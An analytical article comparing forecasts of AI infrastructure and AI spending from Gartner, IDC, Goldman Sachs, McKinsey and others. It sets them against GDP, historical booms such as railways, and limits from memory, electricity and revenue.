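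With that correction, Gartner's figures are fairly consistent. Gibson (2026) reports in *$3,5trn of AI infrastructure spend risks being exposed to impairment* that Gartner expects AI providers to spend nearly $1 trillion on AI infrastructure in 2026. Two-thirds of that is about $680 billion, or 77% of Gartner's $879 billion figure for data-centre systems. The remaining 23% would pay for ordinary servers and for equipment that other companies buy.

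Double counting has the opposite effect. Suppose a cloud company buys a server for $50,000 and, over the server's life, rents it to a software company for $80,000. The software company uses it to run a product that earns $120,000 from customers. Gartner would record the first payment under data-centre systems, the second under cloud infrastructure and the third under software. The total would be $250,000, even though the customers' $120,000 covered the other two payments.

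This is reasonable in a count of what technology vendors sell, and Gartner builds its total from the sales of more than 1,000 vendors. But it makes the total larger than the industry's contribution to GDP, which counts only the value each company adds. Rented infrastructure is a small part of the problem, at $292 billion, or less than 5% of the 2026 total. Software companies' own spending on computing could add considerably more.

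### "AI spending" can include a phone

Series labelled "AI spending" are the hardest to compare with other spending figures. In November 2026 Gartner forecast $4 trillion of AI spending in 2027, including $2.4 trillion for AI infrastructure. That is $1 trillion more than Gartner's forecast for all data-centre systems worldwide, including those not used for AI.

An earlier version of the forecast suggests how this can happen. In September 2025, Gartner (2025) put that year's AI spending at $1.48 trillion. The full table, reprinted by Mid-East.Info, includes $298 billion of smartphones that can run generative AI and $90 billion of PCs with AI features. The full price of such a phone counts as AI spending even if the buyer chose it for its camera. The table also lists $209 billion of AI chips separately from $268 billion of AI servers, although chips account for much of a server's cost.

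IDC's best-known forecast is that AI spending will reach $1.3 trillion in 2029. IDC's *Agentic AI to Dominate IT Budget Expansion Over Next Five Years* (2025) gives a growth rate of 31.9% a year from 2025, which implies spending of about $430 billion in 2025. Less than a month later, Gartner published a figure for 2025 that was more than three times as large.

| AI spending in 2025 | Amount |
|---|---|
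| Gartner, everything | $1,479 billion |
| Without phones and PCs | $1,090 billion |
| Also without separately listed chips | $881 billion |
| Also without AI services | $598 billion |
| IDC | about $430 billion |

So IDC expects less AI spending in 2029 than Gartner counted in 2025. The two firms could still agree on how fast AI is growing, because most of the gap comes from what they include. IDC may well count some services. If so, its definitions of the other categories must be even narrower.

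The announcement's headline also makes the forecast easy to misread, by attributing the $1.3 trillion to "agentic AI". In the text, the figure covers all AI spending, and agents are the reason for its growth. IDC says the $1.3 trillion will exceed 26% of IT spending, which implies an IT market of about $5 trillion in 2029. That looks too low given IDC's December figures. If IT spending grew 10% in 2026, as IDC then expected, it would reach $4.7 trillion that year and would have to grow only 2% a year to reach $5 trillion by 2029.

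Forecasts of AI equipment alone are easier to compare. Gartner expects $957 billion of spending on AI servers in 2027, close to TrendForce's $920 billion. In a presentation, IDC (2026) forecasts that AI infrastructure spending will rise from about $70 billion in 2023 to $890 billion in 2029. Under Gartner's November forecast, spending on AI servers alone would pass $890 billion in 2027, two years earlier.

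### The forecasts beside other large sums

The next table compares forecasts for data centres and robots with spending in 2025. Chipmakers sold about $790 billion of semiconductors that year, and telecom operators invested roughly $300 billion in their networks. Total world investment, including houses, roads and factories, was about $30 trillion, and world GDP was about $117 trillion. The first three columns of results show the forecasts as multiples of the 2025 amount, and the last three show them as percentages.

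| Forecast | Data-centre systems | Telecom capex | Chip sales | All IT | World investment | World GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI investment, 2026: $1.0 trillion (Goldman Sachs) | 2.0 | 3.3 | 1.3 | 18% | 3.3% | 0.9% |
| AI investment, 2027: $1.5 trillion (Goldman Sachs) | 3.0 | 5.0 | 1.9 | 27% | 5.0% | 1.3% |
| AI data centres, 2030: $1.3 trillion (McKinsey, middle scenario) | 2.6 | 4.3 | 1.6 | 23% | 4.3% | 1.1% |
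| AI infrastructure, 2030: $3.5 trillion (middle of Jensen Huang's range) | 6.9 | 11.7 | 4.4 | 63% | 12% | 3.0% |
| Humanoids in China, 2030: $15 billion (Morgan Stanley) | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Humanoids, 2040: $554 billion (Berg Insight) | 1.1 | 1.8 | 0.7 | 10% | 1.8% | 0.5% |
| Humanoids, 2050: $5 trillion (Morgan Stanley) | 9.9 | 16.7 | 6.3 | 90% | 17% | 4.3% |

The telecom column shows operators' investment rather than their customers' spending. Customers paid $1.55 trillion for telecom and pay-TV services in 2025, according to International Finance's *Global telecom spending hit USD 1.55 trillion in 2025, says IDC report*. Comparing data-centre capex with that figure would understate the size of the AI boom relative to telecoms by a factor of about five.

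AI investment in 2026 is more than three times what the world's telecom operators invest in a year, but only about 3% of world investment. Enough money therefore exists, though investors may not keep directing it to data centres. Huang's figure is much larger, equal to about one in every eight or nine dollars invested worldwide in 2025.

Comparing the distant robot forecasts with 2025 is unfair, because the world economy will be larger in the years they cover. If world GDP grows 5% a year including inflation, it will reach almost $400 trillion in 2050, and the bank's $5 trillion for humanoids will be 1.3% of it. If the bank means dollars at today's prices, and the economy grows 2.7% a year after inflation, the share is 2.2%. All the phones, computers and other devices in Gartner's total came to about 0.7% of GDP in 2025, so humanoids would need two to three times that share. The car industry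 achieved something similar in the last century, so the figure isn't impossible, but humanoid sales were well under $1 billion in 2025.

The forecast spending on agents is much smaller. IDC expects a billion agents to cost $68 billion to run in 2029, which is about 1% of the world's IT spending in 2025.

### Which forecasts need IT to take a larger share of the economy?

World IT spending was equal to 4.8% of world GDP in 2025. This is a ratio rather than a true share because of the double counting, but changes in it are still informative.

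The table shows the result for each forecast if world GDP grows 5% a year including inflation, all other IT spending grows at the same rate, and two-thirds of data-centre investment goes on equipment. McKinsey's row includes $250 billion a year for conventional computing, the average in its scenario.

| Forecast | Data-centre equipment as a share of GDP | Change from 2025 | IT spending as a share of GDP |
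|---|---|---|---|
| Actual, 2025 | 0.4% | | 4.8% |
| Gartner, 2027 | 1.1% | +0.6 points | 5.4% |
| PwC, 2030 | 0.5% | +0.1 points | 4.8% |
| McKinsey, 2030 | 0.7% | +0.3 points | 5.0% |
| Jensen Huang, 2030 | 1.3–1.8% | +0.9 to 1.4 points | 5.7–6.1% |

The long-range forecasts from PwC and McKinsey require equipment spending to rise only slightly as a share of GDP from its 2025 level. If Gartner's 2027 forecast is right, that share would have to fall over the next three years to match either of them. Huang's forecast requires a further rise beyond the one Gartner predicts.

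Gartner's full forecast for 2027 is more demanding than its row in the table because it also expects software spending to grow by about 15% a year. That would raise the ratio for all IT spending to about 5.7%, nearly a percentage point higher than in 2025. Its forecast is less demanding after 2027. It expects AI providers to spend $6 trillion from 2027 to 2030, an average of $1.5 trillion a year, which is about what Goldman Sachs expects the world to invest in AI in 2027 alone.

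The real rise in IT's share would probably be larger than these figures, because the companies that buy the equipment hope to earn the money back by selling cloud services and software, which also count as IT spending.

If IT takes a larger share of GDP, something else has to take a smaller one, and this has begun in the United States. The economist Jason Furman calculates in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026) that private investment outside computers, communications equipment and data centres fell from 16.8% of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1%. Spending on non-residential construction other than data centres and power fell 13% in a year, adjusted for costs, and spending on factories fell 22%. Data centres didn't necessarily cause all of these declines, but they compete for the same builders and add to the pressure on interest rates.

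### Railways, electricity and fibre

When Gartner (2026) raised its IT forecast in July, its analyst John-David Lovelock called the computing capacity for AI "the largest infrastructure project ever attempted by humanity". That is plausible in dollars, but economies were far smaller in the past, so shares of GDP make a fairer comparison. Van Nieuwerburgh gives average shares for four American booms, and the cumulative column multiplies each average by the number of years.

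| Investment in the United States | Years | Average share of GDP | Cumulative, in years of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Railways | 1865–1890 | 2.4% | 0.62 |
| Electrification | 1905–1925 | 1.1% | 0.23 |
| Interstate highways | 1956–1973 | 1.6% | 0.29 |
| Telecoms and fibre | 1996–2003 | 0.8% | 0.06 |
| AI, projected in March 2026 | 2025–2032 | 2.8% | 0.22 |
| AI, later projection | 2025–2032 | 3.6% | 0.29 |

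In March he projected a total of $8.2 trillion over the eight years. He later raised it to $10.3 trillion, according to *The $10 trillion question*, a podcast page from Brookings, the Washington research institute that published the revised paper.

On these figures, AI would be the most intense of the booms, but the railways would still be about twice as large in total, because Americans kept building them for a quarter of a century. Only the AI rows are forecasts. The March figure assumes that developers add 200 gigawatts of data centres in the United States. The source bases this on announced and planned projects, and says "as much as" that could be built. The country had about 50 gigawatts in operation and 36 under construction. If a third of the spending in the later projection never happened, its average would fall to 2.4%, the same as the railways'.

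Actual spending is already high. Furman puts American investment in data centres, computers and communications equipment at about 2.5% of GDP, or $840 billion a year, including computers that companies would have bought without AI. Spending above the 2015–2022 trend reached 1.3% of GDP in the third quarter of 2026. A single quarter near the top of a boom will look large beside the 0.8% for telecoms, which is an average that includes the quiet years at each end and so understates how large that boom was in 2000.

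Liaquat Ahamed, a historian of the American railway boom of the 1870s, estimates that investment during the boom was comparable to 2–3% of GDP. The boom ended in the crash of 1873, and in *The AI spending boom terrifies me* (Ahamed, 2026) he says he is "genuinely frightened" by its resemblance to the AI boom. But the share of GDP alone is weak grounds for predicting a crash. Investment in the interstate highways averaged 1.6% of GDP for eighteen years and ended without one, because governments paid for the roads and did not need them to make a profit.

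The spending differs more in what it leaves behind than in its amount. Railway track laid in the 1880s was still economically useful in the 1920s, and locomotives and rolling stock lasted twenty to forty years, according to Princeton CITP's *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns*. Fibre-optic cable also stays usable for decades, so buyers could acquire the networks of bankrupt telecom companies cheaply and use them years later.

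AI chips last perhaps five years, and on Van Nieuwerburgh's cost figures, about 68% of spending goes on IT equipment. If investors spent the same amount every year from 2025 to 2032, the equipment bought in the first three years would be out of use by the end of 2032, leaving about three-quarters of what they had paid for in use. Five years later, without new purchases, only the buildings and power connections would remain, which account for about a third of the original spending. By contrast, a railway investor who stopped spending in 1890 still had nearly all of the railway in 1895.

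### What the boom adds to American GDP

Van Nieuwerburgh writes that AI infrastructure accounted for essentially all the growth in American GDP in the last quarter of 2025, but Furman estimates that the buildout had raised GDP by only about 0.3% by the third quarter of 2026.

Imports explain most of the difference. When an American company buys a $1 million server from Taiwan, investment rises by $1 million, but statisticians subtract the same amount as imports when they calculate GDP, so the purchase adds nothing to American output. Furman assumes that 75% of the extra spending goes on imports, with a share of about 90% for computers but only 10% for construction. The extra spending equals 1.3% of GDP, so the quarter that isn't spent on imports is about 0.3% of GDP.

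Furman used FRB/US, the Federal Reserve's 284-equation model of the economy, to account for the spending's side effects. In the model, workers and suppliers spend some of their extra income, which adds to demand. This is roughly offset by lower investment in housing and elsewhere, because the Federal Reserve raises interest rates to restrain inflation.

Furman thinks the stock market boom that came with the buildout matters more than the buildout itself, because households whose shares have risen spend more. Once he includes this spending, the boom has raised GDP by about 0.6% and lowered unemployment by about 0.3 percentage points, compared with about 0.1 points from the buildout alone. Seven companies account for about two-fifths of the rise in American share values since ChatGPT's launch.

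If the extra investment levels off at 1.6% of GDP, the level he expects at the end of 2026, he estimates that construction alone will have raised GDP by about 0.45% by the end of 2028. If it keeps growing by half a per cent of GDP a year, he estimates about 0.7%. If the boom ended and share prices lost their AI gains, growth would be about half a percentage point lower in the following year and a quarter of a point lower the year after, which is well short of a recession.

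That last result may be an underestimate. Furman warns in *What If?* that the model tends to produce small effects, partly because its equations are based on calm periods, and that it handles the financial system poorly. It would therefore underestimate the effect of a fall in AI shares that also caused defaults on data-centre loans.

His estimates also leave out any productivity gains from using AI, which could eventually matter far more than the construction. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) conclude from evidence up to about June 2026 that the effect on total productivity appears small so far. They attribute the recent pickup in productivity growth to causes that predate the spread of generative AI. Furman thinks a small gain has begun, but calls the signs "debatable and not large".

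### Computing capacity is growing faster than spending

A dollar buys more computing every year, which dollar comparisons with railways don't reflect. By Epoch AI's count, the world had about 15 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If annual sales of computing power have always grown 2.5-fold a year, as they have recently, chipmakers sold about 9 million H100-equivalents in 2025. At the same growth rate, they would sell about 22 million in 2026 and 56 million in 2027.

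| End of year | Sold during the year | Installed stock |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 9 million | 15 million |
| 2026 | 22 million | 37 million |
| 2027 | 56 million | 94 million |

Sales over the three years come to about 88 million H100-equivalents, close to Li and Bye's estimate of about 83 million from memory shipments. The stock of AI computing would grow more than sixfold in two years, while spending on data-centre systems grows 2.7-fold from 2025 to 2027 by Gartner's figures.

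Gartner expects spending on AI servers to rise by 81% in 2027. If that buys 2.5 times as much computing, the price of a unit of computing falls by 27%, despite expensive memory. If spending stayed flat after 2027 and prices kept falling at that rate, the amount of computing added each year would still grow by 38% annually. By the end of 2030 the world would have roughly 400 million H100-equivalents, about 27 times the stock at the end of 2025, assuming everything installed before 2026 had been scrapped.

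## Can chips, electricity and revenue support the forecasts?

Chipmakers could probably supply enough chips for the 125 gigawatts of AI data centres in McKinsey's central scenario by the end of 2028, two years early. Connecting all those data centres to electricity by then will be harder. For the investment to pay off, customers will also have to spend several times what they spend on AI now.

The estimate for chips comes from Goldman Sachs, which combined chip companies' guidance to investors with its own forecasts. The bank expects the world to add about 20 gigawatts of AI capacity in 2026, 35 in 2027 and 57 in 2028, according to 张, in *AI资本开支冲向1.7万亿美元，回报要达到什么水平才算合理？*. Adding the 13 gigawatts in McKinsey's scenario for 2025 brings the total for 2025 through 2028 to about 125 gigawatts.

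### Memory and packaging

Memory is the scarcest part of an AI chip. Epoch AI estimates that it accounted for 63% of spending on AI chip components at the end of 2025, up from 52% in early 2024. Total component spending rose from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and high-bandwidth memory made up about two-thirds of the increase.

The Korean company SK hynix, a leading maker of this memory, says customers have asked for more than twice as much as it can ship, according to Nexithon Technologies' *SK hynix sold out its memory through 2029* (2026). Customers who expect rationing may ask for more than they need, so the real shortfall could be smaller. The company has long-term agreements with 14 customers for more than half of its planned output in 2027 and 2028. The claim that it has sold out through 2029 is partly based on deals still under negotiation.

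In the third quarter of 2026, SK hynix made an operating profit of 83.3 trillion won on revenue of 104.6 trillion won, a margin of 80%. Its prices reflect scarcity far more than production costs, since they could fall by almost three-quarters and still leave a 20% margin. Alderson shows that ordinary computer memory has also become expensive, with the price of one common type rising from $110 to $415 between May and December 2025.

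TrendForce expects memory output to grow 27% in 2027, far less than the 2.5-fold yearly growth in the computing power of newly sold AI chips. For both rates to hold that year, AI chips would have to take a larger share of the memory, do more computing with each gigabyte, or both, for a combined increase of about twofold.

That seems achievable for a year. Epoch AI finds that the combined speed at which newly shipped AI chips can read their memory has been growing 4.0- to 4.5-fold a year, partly because each new generation of memory is faster. Buyers can also accept slower memory. Nexithon Technologies reports that Nvidia cut the memory speed of its Rubin chips by 13% so that more of the suppliers' output would qualify.

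The trend seems much less likely to last until 2030. At 27% growth a year, memory output in 2030 would be 2.6 times the 2026 level, while computing power sold would be 39 times as high at its current growth rate. Each unit of memory output would then have to support 15 times as much AI computing as in 2026. Growth in computing power sold will therefore probably slow unless new factories raise memory output much faster.

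Alderson expects many new factories to reach volume production in 2028, but SK hynix expects demand to exceed supply through 2030, according to Evertiq's *SK hynix expects memory shortage to last through 2030* (2026). Roach (2026) reports in *SK Hynix says 2027 will be the 'worst year' for memory shortage* that the company's chief executive thinks the shortage will be worst in 2027. SK hynix benefits if customers believe these forecasts and sign long contracts.

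Advanced packaging, the step that joins the processor and the memory stacks into one unit, looks like less of a constraint. Its share of component spending fell from 19% to 15% over the same two years. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, Broadcom, which makes AI chips for Google, shipped about 65% more of them in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, all of which needed packaging. Broadcom has told investors that its customers will install 10 gigawatts of its chips in its 2027 financial year and 20 gigawatts in the next.

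Goldman's forecasts require packaging firms to handle roughly 75% more in 2027 than in 2026, and almost three times as much by 2028. If additions then stayed at 57 gigawatts a year, packaging capacity wouldn't have to grow further by 2030. Packaging plants also take less time to build than memory factories, so memory is more likely to run short first.

### Electricity and construction time

The world as a whole generates enough electricity. Average output is about 3,500 gigawatts, and the 112 gigawatts that Goldman expects from 2026 to 2028 would use about 3% of that even if they ran constantly at full power.

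The difficulty is getting power to particular places quickly. Americans use just under 500 gigawatts of electricity on average. If half of the new capacity went to the United States, it could raise national demand by more than a tenth in three years, after two decades of almost no growth.

American data centre capacity would grow by 72% by the end of 2027 if developers finished everything under construction in early 2026. This figure is best read as a maximum. Van Nieuwerburgh's upper-end projection adds an average of 25 gigawatts a year, which would more than triple capacity, from about 50 gigawatts in early 2026 to about 170 by the end of 2030.

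The cost of new power supply is a smaller obstacle than the time it takes to get it. In Goldman Sachs's March estimate, new power supply accounts for $39 billion of the $765 billion spent in 2026, or 5%, so doubling the price of power equipment would add only 5% to the total. But a gigawatt of capacity contains about $29 billion of computing equipment, which loses almost $6 billion in value each year it sits unused. A company waiting for power can afford to pay far more than usual for generators that arrive a year sooner.

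Builders have become faster at putting up single sites. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity in one data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Epoch AI and EPRI, an electricity research institute, project that the biggest training run of 2030 will draw 4 to 16 gigawatts, and the largest sites would still have to grow a lot to host it alone. According to Epoch AI, companies were planning campuses of 1 to 5 gigawatts in 2024. Developers can divide a training run among several campuses, so no single grid connection has to supply it all.

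### Would anyone use the chips?

Epoch AI found in May 2026 that demand for tokens is growing about tenfold a year, while the capacity to produce them is growing 3.4-fold. This suggests that companies will find uses for all the chips they can install. The capacity estimate covers Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 chips, which provided about 40% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Epoch AI modelled how fast these chips could run Kimi K2.6, then corrected the result using real tests, in which the chips achieved about 30% of their rated memory speed.

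Capacity falls 40-fold when the input per request grows from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens. Agents send the longest requests, so a shortage would affect them first.

The demand figure is weaker because it comes mainly from token counts for Google and for all providers combined, both of which grew about tenfold in a year. Google generates many of its tokens for free search summaries, which may use small models, so a tenfold rise in tokens doesn't mean customers will pay ten times as much.

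Epoch's highest demand estimate, which is based on software engineers, would also require employers to spend more than they are likely to soon. Apple reportedly lets some of its engineers use $300 of tokens a day. If all of the roughly 14 million engineers who use AI daily used that much, the total would be about $1.1 trillion over 250 working days.

The market shows signs of a compute shortage. Anthropic made subscribers use up their limits faster at peak hours, and OpenAI began closing its video service Sora while its coding assistant Codex reached 4 million weekly developers, according to Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*. Rationing is ambiguous evidence, because a flat-fee subscriber who runs agents all day can lose a company money even when chips are plentiful. Prices are better evidence, and Goldman finds that cloud companies currently charge well above the price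 it assumes for the long run, as 赵 reports.

Epoch expects that if the shortage worsens, the largest models will become more expensive and most users will move to smaller ones, which are cheaper to run and improving quickly. Demand measured in tokens could then keep growing without bringing in much more revenue.

Epoch AI's September 2025 report *AI in 2030*, which Google DeepMind commissioned, extrapolated recent growth to 2030 and checked whether investment, chips, data or electricity would stop it. It found that the computing power used to train the largest models could keep growing four- to fivefold a year, reaching 1,000 times the 2025 level by 2030. The chips for the largest training cluster would then cost about $200 billion.

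The report found no single compelling reason for these trends to end before 2030. It listed nervous investors, tight regulation, and shortages of chips or energy as the most likely causes of a slowdown. Its assessment predates most of the memory price rise, and some of its projections already look low. It projected that AI data centres would account for 1.2% of world electricity demand in 2030 in one passage, and a little over 2% in another. Adding Goldman's figures for 2026 and 2027 to the 44 gigawatts that McKinsey counted in 2025 gives 99 gigawatts. If the data centres drew 60% of that on average, they would use about 1.7% of the world's electricity by the end of 2027.

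### How much revenue would pay for the spending?

A data centre has to earn back its cost before its equipment wears out, plus a return for investors. A rough formula for the revenue it needs each year is:

revenue = capex × (1/asset life + required return) ÷ operating margin before depreciation

Depreciation is the share of the original cost that a company charges to each year of an asset's life. The operating margin before depreciation is the share of revenue left after costs such as electricity, staff and sales. For $1.5 trillion of capex, with a five-year life, a 10% return and a 60% margin, the formula gives:

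$1.5 trillion × (0.20 + 0.10) ÷ 0.60 = $750 billion

This slightly overstates the need because it charges the 10% return on the full original cost every year, even after customers' payments have recovered part of it. A mortgage-style calculation charges the return only on the unrecovered balance.

| Asset life | Rough formula | Mortgage method |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $1,083 billion | $1,005 billion |
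| 4 years | $875 billion | $789 billion |
| 5 years | $750 billion | $659 billion |
| 6 years | $667 billion | $574 billion |
| 10 years | $500 billion | $407 billion |

Assuming that chips last three years instead of five raises the required revenue by almost half, so this assumption can determine whether the investment looks profitable.

Each of these sums pays for only one year's investment. If the world spent $1.5 trillion every year, equipment bought in five different years would be in use by the fifth year. The revenue needed would then be $3.75 trillion a year by the rough formula, or about $2.8 trillion by the mortgage method with a 15-year life for buildings. Even the lower figure is well above the $1.68 trillion that Gartner expects the world to spend on all software in 2027.

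Goldman Sachs's estimate is much lower. Its strategists think the five largest American cloud companies need about $300 billion of AI revenue a year to break even, according to الاقتصادية's *إنفاق عمالقة الذكاء الاصطناعي مرشح لتجاوز 1.2 تريليون دولار في 2027* (2026). A separate study by Goldman's technology analysts, which covers $1.73 trillion of spending by six companies in 2026 and 2027, shows how to reach a figure like this.

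| Change to the calculation | Revenue needed each year |
|---|---|
| Starting point: the example above | $750 billion |
| Raise capex to $1.73 trillion | $865 billion |
| Require no return | $577 billion |
| Let the 30% spent on land and buildings last 15 years | $461 billion |
| Count only electricity, staff and maintenance as running costs | $310 billion |

Requiring no return lowers the figure the most. A company that breaks even gets its money back after several years but earns nothing for the risk, so $300 billion is enough to avoid a loss but not to justify investing.

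Goldman assumes running costs of $836 million a year per gigawatt, or about $34 billion in total, which is reasonable for a company that rents out servers. A company that sells AI models to the public also pays for salespeople, customer support and serving free users, so a 60% margin is more realistic for it, and may even be generous.

赵 reports that with a 15% return, the analysts' answer rises to between $465 billion and $476 billion a year. But 张's account shows that they apply the 15% to average annual spending, $863 billion, rather than to the whole $1.73 trillion. Applying it to the whole sum would raise the answer to about $640 billion. By the middle of 2029, however, the companies will have written off about 40% of the investment. A 15% return on the rest would require roughly $510 billion, so Goldman's figure is somewhat low but not badly wrong.

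Its assumption about how long chips last matters more. If computing equipment lasted three years instead of five, yearly depreciation would rise by $161 billion and the required revenue would rise to about $630 billion. Amazon says its servers take about three years to break even and last five or six. If that's right, the profit comes in the later years, and servers that lasted only three years would roughly break even.

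Current prices are high enough to meet Goldman's target of a 15% return. That return requires annual revenue of $11.6 billion per gigawatt, and Morgan Stanley assumes that companies can earn $22.9 billion by renting out AI chips. Rents could therefore fall by about half before returns dropped below 15%, and by almost three-quarters before the companies lost money. Rents could fall that far once supply catches up, because older chips have to compete with newer ones that do the same work more cheaply.

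### What AI companies earn now

Anthropic took in nearly $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 12 times as much as a year earlier and more than in the first half of the year (Kitson 2026, *Anthropic posts nearly $17bn in third-quarter revenue*). By the end of October its annualised revenue, a recent period's sales projected over a full year, was about $81 billion. In the filing that disclosed this, Anthropic also warns that growth may slow sharply (Ehsan 2026, *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion*).

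OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, the same as two months earlier and about 20% below its own expectations (Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*). Revenue had grown by 50% between the second and third quarters. People familiar with the company partly blame a poor reception for its GPT-6.2 model, and competitors are gaining customers, so this slowdown doesn't necessarily mean that demand for AI has stalled.

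Together, the two companies have about $131 billion of annualised revenue, 44% of Goldman's break-even figure and 17% of the $750 billion in the example. The comparison is rough because it leaves out what Google and Microsoft earn from their own AI products, and Meta's extra advertising sales from better recommendations, which no company reports as AI revenue. But Goldman's broader estimate of AI revenue is also still below break-even.

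Combined cloud revenue growth at Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Oracle reached 48% in the second quarter of 2026, compared with 25% in 2024. Cloud revenue can't be added to the AI companies' revenue, because those companies are among the biggest cloud customers. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter, more than half of its revenue.

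Amazon, Microsoft and Google also had a backlog of about $1.69 trillion in signed cloud contracts still to be delivered at the end of June, up 152% in a year. Goldman calculates that the three need about $1 trillion of revenue from 2028 to 2030, equal to 59% of that backlog, to earn a 15% return on their 2026 and 2027 spending. But the backlog includes some commitments unrelated to cloud services, and a substantial part comes from a few AI companies that rely on investors to pay their bills.

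Anthropic, one of those customers, has agreed to $900.9 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, and expects to incur $451.6 billion of the cost by the end of 2030, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). That averages about $108 billion a year, a third more than its current annualised revenue. The company can afford this only if it keeps growing, and if it can't pay, its suppliers' backlog will shrink too.

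### Where the money comes from

Until recently the large cloud companies paid for data centres mostly from their profits, but that source is nearly used up. Meta's free cash flow, the cash from its operations minus its capital spending, fell 91% to $784 million in the second quarter of 2026, Stanciuc reports. Goldman's strategists say the largest cloud companies' capital spending now exceeds the cash from their operations.

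Borrowing has filled part of the gap. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle took on $121 billion of debt in 2025 through November, compared with an average of $28 billion a year over the previous five years, according to Fortune (2025). All except Oracle had little debt for their size, so they could afford the extra borrowing.

Other arrangements are harder for outsiders to follow. *AI infrastructure investment will power past $1,3trn by 2027* (Gibson, 2026) lists several that S&P Global Ratings is watching, including joint ventures and special purpose vehicles, which are separate companies set up to own one project. Such a company can borrow the money for a data centre and lease the building to a cloud company. The cloud company may also promise to make up the difference if the building is worth less than an agreed amount when the lease ends. The debt belongs to the separate company,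 but a fall in demand could still leave the cloud company with a large bill.

AI companies rely more on shareholders. Anthropic raised $81 billion when it listed its shares in November, at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026). OpenAI has struggled to complete a $20 billion funding round, even after lowering both the amount and its target valuation. It expects to use up $45 billion of cash in 2026 and has $130 billion on its balance sheet, enough for almost three years at that rate.

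Some suppliers also fund their customers. Amazon and Alphabet have invested in Anthropic and sell it computing capacity. Suppose a cloud company invests $10 billion in an AI company, which spends it all on the cloud company's servers. The cloud company can report $10 billion of revenue even though no outside customer has paid for anything. It receives shares in the AI company, and the servers do real work, but the revenue isn't evidence of demand from the public.

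This matters more for some companies than for others. Anthropic had about $17 billion in revenue in the third quarter and spent about $10 billion on computing, so its payments to cloud companies don't depend entirely on investors. However, *Anthropic’s quarterly revenue jumps to $17B, losses grow ahead of IPO* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that its losses are growing. OpenAI had an operating loss of $13.5 billion in the same quarter on revenue of at most about $12 billion, so it spent at least two dollars for each dollar it earned.

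### Is it a bubble?

People who call the boom a bubble argue that AI couldn't plausibly earn the required revenue. Dubach's *AI Capex Arms Race* cites the consultancy Bain's calculation that the planned spending needs $2 trillion in annual revenue in 2030, and that even the most aggressive adoption would produce only $1.2 trillion. It also cites the economist Daron Acemoglu, who expects AI to raise GDP by just 1.1–1.6% over ten years because it can do only about 5% of the economy's tasks cheaply enough.

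If Acemoglu is right, AI would add roughly $370 billion to $540 billion a year to the US economy at its current size. AI companies could capture only part of that, and the current spending would be very hard to justify. But his estimate depends on the 5% share, which rises as models become cheaper and more capable. Dubach's starting figure of about $60 billion in AI revenue is already out of date, since Anthropic alone now exceeds it.

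Goldman Sachs' *A generational infrastructure buildout might hinge on AI agents* makes a narrower case for a glut. If chatbots answered 5 trillion queries a year, the companies behind them would earn only about $27 billion. If the cost of running models fell 1,000-fold over ten years, the computing for those queries would cost less than $1 billion a year. Chat alone can't use all the capacity of the data centres now under construction, so the investment depends on uses that need more computing, such as agents.

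The main reply is that buyers are already competing for everything the industry can make. *2027 memory capacity reportedly sold out as buyers quietly lock in supply* (Han, 2026) reports that memory makers had committed much of their 2027 output by August 2026. The managers of the three largest cloud companies all say a lack of capacity is limiting their sales, and Goldman thinks spending from 2023 to 2025 has earned good returns. Empty servers and falling rents have not appeared yet, as they would if companies were building unwanted data centres.

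Share prices don't show the usual signs of a mania either. The typical AI infrastructure company traded at 22 times its expected profits in September, down from 32 times in April. But those profits depend on the boom, so the lower ratio is only limited reassurance. SK hynix's 80% margin, for instance, lasts only while its customers keep outbidding one another for memory.

Full order books are also better evidence about 2027 than about 2030. Most buyers are building for demand they expect later, and some are paying with investors' money. When OpenAI's slowdown became public on 4 December, shares in CoreWeave, which rents out AI servers, fell 12% in a day. Nvidia's shares fell 8%, though a Senate hearing with its chief executive the day before had also worried investors.

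Whether revenue can support the forecasts depends largely on how fast it grows. If OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined revenue grew fivefold a year, the rate that Li and Bye extrapolated, it would pass $750 billion in about 13 months. At threefold growth, it would take 19 months. At 50% a year, which would be excellent for almost any other company of their size, it would take until early 2031, when the chips bought in 2027 would be near the end of their useful lives.

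## How accurate were earlier forecasts of this kind?

Earlier forecasts of connected devices, internet traffic and robotaxis were far too high, while forecasts of solar power and recent data-centre spending were far too low.

### Forecasts that were too high

In 2010 Hans Vestberg, then chief executive of the network-equipment maker Ericsson, predicted 50 billion connected devices by 2020. Cisco, which also sells networking equipment, published the same figure a year later. At the end of 2020 the research firm IoT Analytics counted 21.7 billion, or 11.7 billion excluding phones, computers and similar devices.

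Cisco started from 12.5 billion devices in 2010 and expected the number to double every five years, or grow 15% a year. Actual growth to 2020 was just under 6% a year, and that gap of about nine percentage points a year left the 2020 count at less than half the forecast. Ericsson reasoned that anything that could benefit from a connection would get one, but a possible benefit doesn't show that owners will pay for the connection.

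A more damaging claim, that internet traffic doubled every hundred days, came largely from the telecom company WorldCom, and the US Department of Commerce repeated it in 1998. Andrew Odlyzko and Kerry Coffman, researchers at AT&T, collected figures from network operators and found that traffic was roughly doubling every year. Over three years, that is eightfold growth, compared with about 2,000-fold at the claimed rate. In 1995 and 1996 traffic had grown about as fast as claimed, but people kept quoting the rate after growth slowed. Telecom companies laid far more fibre than they could sell, and WorldCom went bankrupt in 2002.

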